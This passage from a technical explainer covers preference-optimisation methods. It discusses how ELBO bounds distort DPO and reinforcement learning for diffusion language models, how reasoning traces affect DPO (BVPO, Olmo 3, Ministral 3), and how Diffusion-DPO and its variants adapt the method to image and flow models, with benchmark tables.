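McAllister and colleagues defend the substitution in reinforcement learning. Their method, flow policy optimisation (FPO), uses PPO to train flow-matching models that control simulated robots. PPO compares the current policy with a slightly older version, which takes the place of the reference policy in the formula above. FPO computes the ratio between the two policies from their ELBOs. They argue that raising this ELBO ratio has two desirable effects: it makes an action more likely and shrinks the gap.

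When the ELBO rises, either the log-likelihood has risen or the gap between the two has shrunk, or both. Jiang and colleagues point out that the log-likelihood can fall if the gap shrinks by more. For example, if an answer starts with a log-probability of −40 and a gap of 3, training could raise its ELBO from −43 to −41 while its log-probability falls to −40.5, because the gap shrinks to 0.5.

This is a minor problem for an answer that training is meant to encourage. The true log-probability is never lower than the ELBO, so once the ELBO rises above −40, the answer must be more likely than it was at the start. A smaller gap also makes later updates more accurate.

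There is also good reason to trust the ELBO early in training. The gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood is never negative, so a gap of zero is a minimum and its gradient is zero. The ELBO and the true log-likelihood therefore have the same gradient at that point. Suppose both orders of the two-word answer have a product of 0.2. Changing the products to 0.21 and 0.19 creates a gap of only about 0.001. Small departures from a well-trained model therefore do little harm, but larger ones can matter a great deal.

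### Rejected answers

The defence fails for answers that training is meant to make less likely. The ELBO is only a lower bound on the log-likelihood, so it can fall while the answer stays just as likely.

Suppose the two-word answer is the rejected one, and both orders start with a product of 0.2. Training then changes the products to 0.39 and 0.01. The answer's probability is still 0.2, but its ELBO has fallen from −1.61 to −2.77. The true log-ratio is 0, but the one computed from the ELBO is −1.16, so the DPO loss falls as if the answer had become less than a third as likely. With products of 0.5 and 0.005, the ELBO would be lower still, at −3.00, although the probability would have risen to 0.25. If one product went to 0.4 and the other towards zero, the ELBO would fall without limit. The DPO loss could then approach zero while the model produced the rejected answer as often as before.

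Training does not have to take this path. When the products are equal, lowering the ELBO pushes both orders down equally and the probability falls as intended. The problem arises when the products differ. If they are 0.39 and 0.01, the first order accounts for 97.5% of the answer's probability, so the gradient of the true log-likelihood gives it 97.5% of the weight. The gradient of the ELBO gives each order half the weight, so half of the push goes into an order that the model almost never uses to reach this answer.

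The way networks produce probabilities tends to make this worse. When training lowers a token's score, its log-probability falls faster if the token is already unlikely. The less likely order therefore falls further behind, widening the gap. For a preferred answer, training raises the less likely order faster, narrowing the gap. Hu and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the gradient of the true log-likelihood is zero and an update changes only the gap.

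A reinforcement-learning method could avoid the problem by learning only from good answers. DPO can't, because every pair includes a rejected answer.

### An upper bound for bad answers

The reinforcement-learning method in *SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad et al., 2025) restores the guarantee by raising the ELBO of answers that score above average and lowering an upper bound on the likelihood of those that score below average. If the upper bound falls far enough, the likelihood must fall too.

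One upper bound on the log-probability is found by squaring the probability ratios, averaging the squares, and taking half the logarithm of the result. For the two-word answer with both products at 0.2, this gives −1.61, the exact log-probability. When the products change to 0.39 and 0.01, the upper bound rises to −1.29, whereas the ELBO falls. Training to lower the upper bound would therefore discourage this change.

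By the same principle, DPO would never overstate the margin if it used lower bounds for the policy's log-probability of the preferred answer and the reference policy's log-probability of the rejected answer, and upper bounds for the other two log-probabilities. Using four ELBOs doesn't guarantee this, because they are all lower bounds.

The exact upper bound is as hard to compute for a real diffusion model as the likelihood itself, so Wang and colleagues use an approximation that handles each token separately. Estimating it from a few samples gives a biased result because the logarithm stays outside the average, so they also tried an equal mixture of the upper bound and the ELBO.

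They tested the choices on LLaDA with two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH500) and two kinds of puzzle. One of the puzzles is Countdown, in which the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over three answer lengths.

| Treatment of below-average answers | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
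| Lower their ELBO | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| Lower their upper bound | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Lower the mixture | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

Lowering the ELBO of bad answers worked much better than ignoring them, so the flaw doesn't make the ELBO useless. The upper bound added a few points on the puzzles and less on mathematics. The researchers chose each run's best checkpoint by its test accuracy, which makes the smallest differences unreliable.

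### Does the gap grow in practice?

Jiang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on FPO, measured the gap in a model small enough to calculate it exactly. The model generates two tokens, each either A or B, in random order. The gap grew substantially during training with FPO. It grew less with the upper-bound method of Wang and colleagues, but was still considerable. The experiment proves that the problem can arise, but doesn't measure how large it is in a model like LLaDA.

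Their remedy, DiPOD, adds a small term to each update that raises the ELBO of the model's own samples, whether good or bad. With exact likelihoods, this term would have no effect on average, because probabilities add up to one and so the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over samples from the current policy. With the ELBO, only the gradient of the gap between it and the log-probability remains, so on average the term only tightens the bound.

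The extra term kept the gap small in the toy model. On LLaDA, it raised FPO's accuracy from 12.5% to 75.4% on Countdown and from 6.9% to 25.8% on Sudoku. Added to the upper-bound method, it raised accuracy from 52.0% to 80.1% on Countdown and from 25.1% to 97.6% on Sudoku. Accuracy in mathematics rose by at most about two points. Results varied widely between random seeds, and the researchers used the same seed for each comparison. The exact gains are therefore uncertain, but the largest would be hard to explain if the gap were harmless.

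Evidence from robot control is harder to interpret. In *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control*, a follow-up to FPO, Yi, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that the original method was unstable on walking robots under all 27 combinations of settings they tried. For actions that turn out worse than expected, they added a penalty that pulls the ELBO ratio back towards 1. The penalty limits growth in the gap, but it also limits how quickly bad actions become less likely. It clearly helped in the walking tasks, but it did worse than ordinary PPO clipping when they fine-tuned robot arms, so they switched it off there. In one test with rare rewards and an untrained action network, the success rate was 7% with the penalty and 73% without it. The gain in walking may therefore come from keeping the robot's behaviour varied rather than from a smaller gap.

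DiPOD's remedy doesn't carry over easily to DPO because it depends on samples from the current policy. On a fixed dataset, raising the ELBO of every answer would also change the answers' likelihoods. For preferred answers, this would amount to the supervised term that some developers already add to the DPO loss, but for rejected answers it would counteract DPO, which pushes their likelihood down. Tightening the bound without these side effects would require DPO to generate new answers throughout training, which it was designed to avoid.

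## What changes when a model reasons before it answers?

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer. They are autoregressive, so one pass through the network gives the exact log-probability of a trace and its answer together. But people often judge only the answer, and the probability of the answer alone is intractable to compute.

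### One answer, many traces

With $z$ for the trace and $y$ for the final answer, the marginal probability of the answer is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z).$$

With GPT-2's vocabulary, traces of 1,000 tokens alone contribute about $10^{4701}$ terms to this sum. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls both the sum and its gradient computationally impractical, and *In-Token Rationality Optimization* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

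Suppose a model can produce only two reasoning traces for a prompt, A and B. Under the reference policy, each trace has a probability of 0.5, and the model gives a certain answer with probability 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B. Training lowers the probability of A to 0.2 and raises that of B to 0.8. It also raises the probability of the answer after B to 0.6.

| Route to the answer | Reference policy | Trained policy | Log-ratio |
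|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A, then the answer | 0.40 | 0.16 | −0.92 |
| Trace B, then the answer | 0.10 | 0.48 | 1.57 |
| Either trace, then the answer | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 |

The answer has become more likely, and DPO should score it with the log-ratio in the last row. Someone who knew only trace A would conclude that it had become much less likely.

### Scoring one trace with its answer

The usual workaround is to keep the trace that the model happened to write and treat trace and answer as a single output. The trace-based loss is

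$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z_w, y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z_w, y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z_l, y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z_l, y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This is ordinary DPO, and it is exact if the judges compared the traces as well as the answers. *PORT* (2024), an early example, pairs sound reasoning with versions that contain corrupted steps, such as changed digits. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) keeps only traces that end in a correct answer, so that its preference labels reflect the quality of the reasoning alone.

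If the judges saw only the answers, the log-ratio for one trace is a noisy estimate of the one DPO needs. It is also too low on average when the traces come from the reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x,y)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(z,y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z,y \mid x)}\right] = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x,y)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(z \mid x,y)\big).$$

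In the example, the reference policy reaches the answer through trace A 80% of the time, so the average log-ratio is $0.8 \times (-0.92) + 0.2 \times 1.57$, or about −0.42, while the true value is 0.25. The error resembles the bound gap of a diffusion model and causes the same problem with rejected answers: the estimated score of a rejected answer can fall just because the policy now reaches it through different traces.

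However, this error disappears at the optimum. If preferences depend only on the answer and follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reward doesn't depend on $z$, so the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every route to a given answer by the same factor. In the example, both routes would grow by 28%, to 0.51 and 0.13, and either trace would give the correct log-ratio of 0.25. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the trace-based loss therefore leads to the same answer probabilities as the marginal one.

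Real datasets contain one or a few traces per answer, and the loss rewards or penalises every token in them. Answer quality only roughly predicts trace quality. In *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score both for Qwen3 models of several sizes and found correlations of 0.46 to 0.50. A preferred answer can easily follow a poor trace, and DPO then reinforces that trace.

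### Mixing in an empty trace

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, try to reduce this noise with a second set of preference pairs. They make the model skip its reasoning by inserting the end-of-trace marker at the start of its response, then sample answers and rank them as before. The empty-trace loss $\mathcal{L}_e$ is the DPO loss on these pairs. Both answers in a pair follow the same empty trace, so its probability cancels from the margin and the loss compares only the answers.

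Their method, bias-variance optimised preference optimisation (BVPO), minimises a weighted average of the two losses. With $g_t$ for the gradient of the trace-based loss and $g_e$ for that of the empty-trace loss, each update follows

$$g_c = \alpha g_t + (1-\alpha) g_e.$$

The trace-based gradient has high variance because it depends heavily on which trace is sampled. The empty-trace gradient avoids that source of variance but may have high bias. It is based on how the model answers without thinking, so it may point in a different direction from the gradient of the marginal loss.

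Zhu and colleagues tested BVPO on three models that DeepSeek had trained to reason but not to follow human preferences. Each model wrote five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt. A reward model ranked the responses by their final answers alone, and the best and worst formed a pair. The table shows win rates on the chat benchmarks, with and without thinking, and average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

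| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2, thinking | Arena-Hard, thinking | Arena-Hard, no thinking | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | None | 5.4 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 44.7 |
| | DPO | 6.4 | 5.1 | 7.2 | 47.8 |
| | BVPO | 8.6 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 48.7 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | None | 15.7 | 16.3 | 16.7 | 60.5 |
| | DPO | 18.3 | 19.1 | 17.7 | 61.0 |
| | BVPO | 26.1 | 24.2 | 24.5 | 62.3 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | None | 48.7 | 65.4 | 65.2 | 74.7 |
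| | DPO | 48.9 | 68.7 | 61.6 | 75.2 |
| | BVPO | 50.6 | 71.5 | 66.8 | 76.1 |

BVPO came first in every column for every model. The abstract reports gains of up to 7.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, 6.8 on Arena-Hard and 4.0 in mathematics. The AlpacaEval 2 gain falls to 5.1 points after correction for answer length. The Arena-Hard gain comes from the 7-billion-parameter model with thinking switched off, and its lead with thinking on was 5.1 points. The mathematics gain is relative to the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, and plain DPO on the same chat prompts gained 3.1 points over that model.

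BVPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 was larger for models whose log-probability variance rose more with thinking on, which supports the explanation based on noise. The variance of the responses' log-probabilities was 10.2 times as high with thinking on as with it off for the 7-billion-parameter model, 3.7 times for the smallest model and 1.2 times for the largest. BVPO's leads were 7.8, 2.2 and 1.7 points, respectively. But this is a comparison of only three models, and Zhu and colleagues measured the variance of log-probabilities, not of gradients.

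### Is the mixture optimal?

Zhu and colleagues prove that mixing reduces the variance due to trace sampling to $\alpha^2$ times that of the trace-based gradient, so equal weights cut it to a quarter. We learn little about the method from this result, because replacing the empty-trace gradient with zero would reduce the variance just as much, and with equal weights that amounts to halving the learning rate.

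A second theorem concerns the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between an estimate and the true marginal gradient. It equals the squared bias plus the variance. As a function of $\alpha$ it is a parabola, and with uncorrelated estimates its lowest point is at

$$\alpha = \frac{V_e + \|b_e\|^2 - b_t \cdot b_e}{V_t + V_e + \|b_t - b_e\|^2},$$

or at the nearer of 0 and 1 if this value lies outside that range. Here $V_t$ and $V_e$ are the variances of the two gradients, and $b_t$ and $b_e$ are their biases. With this weight, the mixture is at least as accurate as the better of the two gradients.

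The theorem is correct, and it would hold for any two vectors, even if one had nothing to do with preferences. But the biases can't be measured, because they are distances from the marginal gradient, which nobody can compute. Zhu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 in all their experiments, a choice the guarantee doesn't cover. Weighting the two gradients equally can't be worse than using the less accurate one alone, but it can easily be worse than using the more accurate one.

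Suppose the true gradient is 1. The trace-based estimate is correct on average but has a variance of 4 for a single pair, while the empty-trace estimate is always 0. The table compares their mean squared errors for one pair and for a batch of 128 pairs, the size used in the experiments.

| | One pair | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight on the trace-based estimate | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| Error with the best weight | 0.80 | 0.03 |
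| Error with the trace-based estimate alone | 4.00 | 0.03 |
| Error with the empty-trace estimate alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Error with equal weights | 1.25 | 0.26 |

Averaging over a batch divides the variance by 128 but leaves the bias unchanged, so the case for an empty trace is much weaker for batches than for single pairs. The assumption that the trace-based estimate is unbiased is reasonable at the start of training, when the policy still equals the reference policy that generated the traces. However, the numbers are invented, and the real variance could be large enough to matter even in a batch.

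A smaller error is also only loosely linked to faster training. The link assumes plain gradient descent and a learning rate equal to the inverse of the loss's smoothness constant, which measures how quickly the gradient can change. The experiments used the AdamW optimiser instead. At lower learning rates, the paper's bound gives variance less weight relative to bias.

The benchmark gains therefore support BVPO as a training method, but not the theory behind it. Zhu and colleagues tried no other loss weights and never trained on the empty-trace loss alone. BVPO also uses two preference pairs per prompt where trace-based DPO uses one, and one of the two directly trains the model to answer without thinking. That alone could explain the gains in no-thinking mode, where DPO made the 8-billion-parameter model worse on Arena-Hard.

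Training in one mode may also affect the other, because they share parameters. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) took one GRPO step on Qwen3-8B, rewarding only correct final answers. The step moved the model's internal activations towards those of its thinking mode. DPO on empty traces might not have this effect, but BVPO's gains in thinking mode could have causes other than lower variance.

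### What developers of open models do

According to *Olmo 3* (2025), most developers of open reasoning models had skipped preference training because they saw it as a way to match human taste rather than improve reasoning. The Olmo team ran DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Further fine-tuning on traces from Qwen3 32B had made their model worse, but the same traces were useful as the preferred responses in pairs with much weaker ones. The labels came from this difference in quality between whole responses, so it makes sense to include the trace in the log-ratio.

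The table shows scores for the 32-billion-parameter model after each stage.

| Test | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |

DPO accounted for most of the total gain in mathematics and programming, but it made the model worse at following precise instructions. Reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after fine-tuning.

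*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes using DPO to fix empty reasoning blocks. After fine-tuning, an 8-billion-parameter model left the block empty in 64.5% of responses, and a larger model did so in 13.2%. Training with DPO on pairs that differed mainly in the reasoning got both models to fill the block. When only one response in a pair has an empty trace, the traces' log-probability ratios don't cancel from the margin, so the loss directly trains the model to reason.

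Training on preferences between traces can also harm a model. *ChainPrune* (2026) reports that reasoning got worse when DPO or SimPO trained models to prefer shorter traces, and attributes this to the way preferred and rejected log-probabilities tend to rise and fall together. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) observed a related but milder problem than likelihood displacement, in which the implicit reward of correct responses stopped growing while the implicit reward of incorrect ones fell sharply. It concludes that ranking one response above another is not enough for reasoning tasks. Olmo 3's gains suggest that this conclusion is too pessimistic, at least when the pairs differ clearly in quality and reinforcement learning follows.

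Reinforcement learning has an advantage when only the answers are judged, because it never needs an answer's marginal probability. The model samples a trace and an answer, a reward model scores the answer, and sampling weights each trace by its probability. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained models this way on about 7,500 chat prompts. With GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 44.0 on three chat benchmarks when it reasoned first and 35.8 when it didn't. Reasoning also helped with PPO and with a form of DPO that sampled its pairs from the policy, but GRPO gave the best results.

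Fresh samples also help DPO because, when a trace comes from the current policy, the gradient of the joint log-probability equals, on average, the gradient of the answer's marginal log-probability. The weight DPO gives each pair still depends on the sampled traces, so some error remains.

*Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral used online DPO as the last stage of training its reasoning models, after reinforcement learning. Mistral removes the reasoning from each response before the reward model compares two of them. The loss uses the reward model's estimated probability that each response is better instead of a hard label. A response that falls into an endless loop is automatically treated as the worse one. This stage substantially improved the 14- and 8-billion-parameter models on chat benchmarks. The 3-billion-parameter model showed no significant gain on public benchmarks, but Mistral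 still released the DPO-trained version because it did better in the company's own human evaluations.

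## How was DPO adapted to image diffusion models?

An image diffusion model, like a reasoning model, can reach the same output through many different sequences of intermediate steps. *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (Wallace, Dang and colleagues, 2023) adapted DPO to such models by comparing whole generation paths instead of finished images. The resulting method, Diffusion-DPO, has a loss that uses the network's errors in predicting noise instead of probabilities. According to *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024), the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 applied Diffusion-DPO to their large base models.

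### From noise to image

A continuous diffusion model works on arrays of numbers instead of tokens. Training takes a clean image $y_0$ and mixes it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$y_t = \alpha_t\, y_0 + \sigma_t\, \epsilon.$$

As $t$ rises from 0 to $T$, $\alpha_t$ shrinks and $\sigma_t$ grows until $y_t$ is almost pure noise. A network takes $y_t$, $t$ and the prompt $x$ as input and is trained to predict $\epsilon$ by minimising the squared error. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise $y_T$ and removes a little of it at each step. Each step draws $y_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian distribution whose mean depends on the network's prediction.

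The sequence of images from $y_T$ to $y_0$ is a path. Its probability density is easy to compute, because it is a product of Gaussian densities. The density of the finished image is an integral over every path that could have led to it:

$$\pi(y_0 \mid x) = \int \pi(y_{0:T} \mid x)\, dy_{1:T}.$$

Stable Diffusion 1.5 represents an image by 16,384 numbers, so with 1,000 steps the integral has about 16 million dimensions.

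An image's density can be calculated exactly for a closely related model, which turns noise into images by solving an ordinary differential equation. The equation adds no randomness, so each image comes from one starting noise, and its density can be calculated as it is for a flow-matching model. If the network's predictions are perfect, this model produces the same distribution of images as the diffusion model. But solving the equation takes many passes through the network, and DPO would need gradients through all of them for both images in every pair. Lai and colleagues add that gradients through such a long chain can vanish or explode.

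### Scoring the whole path

Diffusion-DPO starts from a version of the RLHF objective that gives a reward $R$ to each path and penalises the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over paths. This penalty is never smaller than the one on finished images. The same algebra as in ordinary DPO gives

$$R(x, y_{0:T}) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_{0:T} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{0:T} \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

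If the reward depends only on the finished image, then at the optimum the probabilities of all denoising paths to the same image are multiplied by the same factor, as with reasoning traces that lead to the same answer. The larger penalty therefore doesn't change the optimal distribution of images, provided the model is flexible enough.

A preference dataset contains only finished images, so Diffusion-DPO defines an image's reward as the average reward of the paths by which the policy could have produced it. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the path loss

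$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{path}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{paths}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^w_{0:T} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w_{0:T} \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^l_{0:T} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l_{0:T} \mid x)}\right]\right)\right].$$

The average path log-ratio exceeds the image's log-ratio by the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference policy's distributions over paths to that image. This excess is zero at the start of training, and it is also zero at the optimum if the reward depends only on the finished image.

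The path loss is still impractical. Estimating the inner average requires finding random paths that end at exactly the given image, and Lai and colleagues note that each path then requires computing 100 to 1,000 log-densities from both models.

### One step at a time

Both models start from the same noise distribution, so the log-ratio of a path splits exactly into a sum over its steps:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{0:T} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{0:T} \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{t-1} \mid y_t, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{t-1} \mid y_t, x)}.$$

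This sum is $T$ times the average over a randomly chosen step, which suggests training on one random step per pair. The obstacle is that the average sits inside the log-sigmoid. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, Jensen's inequality allows it to move outside at the price of a larger loss. With $\Delta_t$ for the preferred image's log-ratio at step $t$ minus the rejected image's,

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta T\, \mathbb{E}_t[\Delta_t]\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_t\big[-\log \sigma(\beta T \Delta_t)\big].$$

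Suppose there are two steps, with values of $\beta T \Delta_t$ of 3 and −1. The loss at their average, 1, is 0.31, but the average of their separate losses is 0.68. The bound therefore penalises a policy that does well at some noise levels and badly at others, even if its log-ratio over the whole path is acceptable. The average over noisy images moves outside the log-sigmoid in the same way.

The bound still requires the noisy images that the policy would have passed through while generating $y_0$. Diffusion-DPO replaces them with images from the noising process, which adds noise to the finished image to produce $y_t$ for any $t$ in one operation. The paths of a perfectly trained diffusion model would match the noising process, but preference training moves the policy away from this match. The replacement can raise or lower the loss, so the result no longer bounds the path loss. With this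 replacement, the path log-ratio averaged over all steps becomes the difference between two ELBOs, which introduces the bound-gap error.

Developers who generate their own training images can avoid the replacement by keeping the paths. According to Liu and colleagues' survey, D3PO, a similar method, takes its noisy images from the model's own generation process. This isn't possible with a public dataset that contains only finished images.

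The noising process also has an exact Gaussian distribution for $y_{t-1}$ given $y_t$ and $y_0$. Averaging a step's log-ratio over that distribution gives

$$\omega_t\left(\|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(y_t)\|^2\right),$$

where $\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\epsilon_\theta$ are the two models' noise predictions and $\omega_t$ depends only on the noise level. An image scores well if the policy predicts its noise better than the reference policy does. Most implementations also replace $\beta T \omega_t$ with a constant $\kappa$. With $e = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(y_t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)\|^2$ for the change in error on each image, the final loss is

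$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Diffusion\text{-}DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(-\kappa\,(e^w - e^l)\big)\big].$$

A training step needs four noise predictions per pair, two of them from the frozen reference policy.

| Step in the derivation | Status |
|---|---|
| Penalise divergence between paths instead of images | Upper bound on the original penalty |
| Solve for the reward and cancel the partition function | Exact |
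| Split the path's log-ratio into steps | Exact |
| Move the average outside the log-sigmoid | Upper bound on the path loss |
| Replace the policy's paths with the noising process | Approximation, in either direction |
| Turn log-ratios into squared errors | Exact if both models use the same fixed variance |
| Use the same weight at every noise level | Practical choice |

The constant $\kappa$ absorbs the number of steps and the noise weights, so its values differ greatly from DPO's usual beta of 0.1. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a related loss with values of 2,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 6,000 for the larger SDXL and 100 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

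### What the loss rewards

Suppose that at some noise level the reference policy has a squared error of 10 on the preferred image and 12 on the rejected one, and that $\kappa$ is 1. The table shows the loss for five possible policies.

| Policy | Error on preferred image | Error on rejected image | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference policy | 10 | 12 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Better on the preferred image | 9 | 12 | 1 | 0.31 |
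| Worse on the rejected image | 10 | 13 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Worse on both | 11 | 14 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Better on both | 9 | 11 | 0 | 0.69 |

A policy gets no benefit from improving equally at denoising both images, and one that has become worse at both can get the same loss as one that has improved on the preferred image. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported this image counterpart of likelihood displacement in their paper *Diffusion-SDPO*. When they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO, the errors on preferred and rejected images both tended to rise while the margin kept improving, and image quality could deteriorate.

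Their remedy, Diffusion-SDPO, multiplies the rejected image's gradient by a factor $\lambda$. DPO-Shift does the same in language models with a fixed factor, but Diffusion-SDPO recalculates $\lambda$ at every step so that $\lambda\, g_w \cdot g_l$ never exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are now the gradients of the two errors. A small step then does not raise the error on the preferred image. If $\|g_w\|^2$ is 1 and $g_w \cdot g_l$ is 2, $\lambda$ can be at most 0.5. Full gradients would take too much computation, so Fu and colleagues use gradients with respect to the network's output and shrink $\lambda$ by a fixed safety margin. The guarantee applies to the full gradients, so the practical version satisfies it only approximately.

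### Forward or reverse KL?

Li and colleagues trace the weaknesses of Diffusion-DPO to the divergence it minimises. They prove that when many images sampled from the reference policy replace the pairs, the path loss has the same gradient as a forward KL divergence. The forward KL divergence averages over the optimal policy's outputs, so it is large when the trained policy rarely produces something that the optimal policy produces often. A network that can't match the optimal policy therefore spreads its outputs to cover everything the optimal policy produces. The reverse KL divergence averages over the trained policy's own outputs, so it mainly penalises outputs that the optimal policy rarely produces.

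Li and colleagues' method, divergence minimisation preference optimisation (DMPO), minimises the reverse KL divergence. In a two-dimensional test, the preferred data formed two clusters in a ratio of 6 to 4. Diffusion-DPO spread its samples fairly evenly, while DMPO concentrated on the larger cluster. Li and colleagues count this as better alignment, but it neglects the smaller cluster, which held 40% of the preferred data.

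Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCPO*, classify the flow-model version of Diffusion-DPO as an implicit reverse-KL method instead. Their label describes the RLHF objective behind DPO, which is a reverse KL divergence from the optimal policy. DPO pursues that objective by fitting recorded preferences, however, and this fit behaves like a forward divergence.

Besides changing the direction, DMPO gives the margin a finite target. With its smoothing constant at 0.01, its loss is lowest at a margin of $\log 99$, or about 4.6, whereas Diffusion-DPO keeps pushing the margin up when a pair has only one label. A Diffusion-DPO loss with the same target would be a better comparison. The table gives average scores from ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences, on prompts from the Pick-a-Pic dataset.

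| Training | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred images | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| DMPO | 0.54 | 0.86 |

Training a model simply to imitate the preferred images worked much better than Diffusion-DPO on the older model but worse on SDXL. The training images came from an early version of SDXL and a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the older model probably had more to learn from copying them. Li and colleagues used published Diffusion-DPO models but trained DMPO themselves and chose its best checkpoint, so the comparison is not fully controlled.

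*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) also sets finite targets. Its method, Diffusion LAIR, scores all the images for a prompt with a reward model and gives each a target for improvement in denoising error over the reference policy. On a different set of prompts, it raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's ImageReward score from 0.17 to 0.81, compared with 0.35 for Diffusion-DPO. A variant that used only the identity of the best image still reached 0.78, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the exact scores. The method requires an explicit reward model, which DPO was meant to remove.

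### Supervision at each step

Diffusion-DPO applies the same preference label, based on the finished image, to every noise level, although early steps mostly settle the layout and late steps the details. Step-by-step preference optimisation (SPO) instead generates several candidates for the next step from the same noisy image and uses a reward model trained for noisy images to pick the best and the worst.

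Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, argue that SPO favours fine visual detail over following the prompt. Their method, DDSPO, keeps the Diffusion-DPO loss but changes what the network should predict. Diffusion-DPO compares the network's prediction with the noise added to an image, whereas DDSPO compares it with another model's prediction. DDSPO uses a model of good behaviour for the preferred image and a model of bad behaviour for the rejected one. These can be made by fine-tuning one model on preferred images and another on rejected images. Alternatively, the reference policy can supply both predictions, using the full prompt for good behaviour and a damaged prompt for bad.

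DDSPO removes only part of the approximation, because it takes its targets from a model's denoising steps but still makes its noisy images by adding noise to finished ones. Some of the benefit may simply come from a less random target, since a network's prediction is close to the average of all the noises that could have produced a noisy image.

Kim and colleagues compared Diffusion-DPO and DDSPO on Stable Diffusion 1.4, training both on the same pairs. To make the pairs, they deleted 40% to 70% of the words in each of 200,000 prompts and treated images from the full prompts as preferred to images from the shortened ones. On GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the right objects, colours, numbers and positions, the score rose from 0.425 to 0.484 with Diffusion-DPO and to 0.505 with DDSPO. Both methods moved the images further from real photographs. The Fréchet inception distance,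 which measures that gap, rose from 13.1 to 18.0 with Diffusion-DPO and to 16.4 with DDSPO. DDSPO's smaller rise is to be expected in this test, because its target for preferred images was the reference policy's own prediction.

### Flow models

Many recent image and video generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity. On a straight path from image to noise,

$$y_t = (1-t)\,y_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad v = \epsilon - y_0,$$

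where $t$ runs from 0 to 1. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, adapted Diffusion-DPO to such models as Flow-DPO by replacing noise errors with velocity errors. A squared noise error equals $(1-t)^2$ times the squared velocity error, so a direct translation multiplies the constant in the loss by $(1-t)^2$. At $t = 0.9$, this reduces it to a hundredth.

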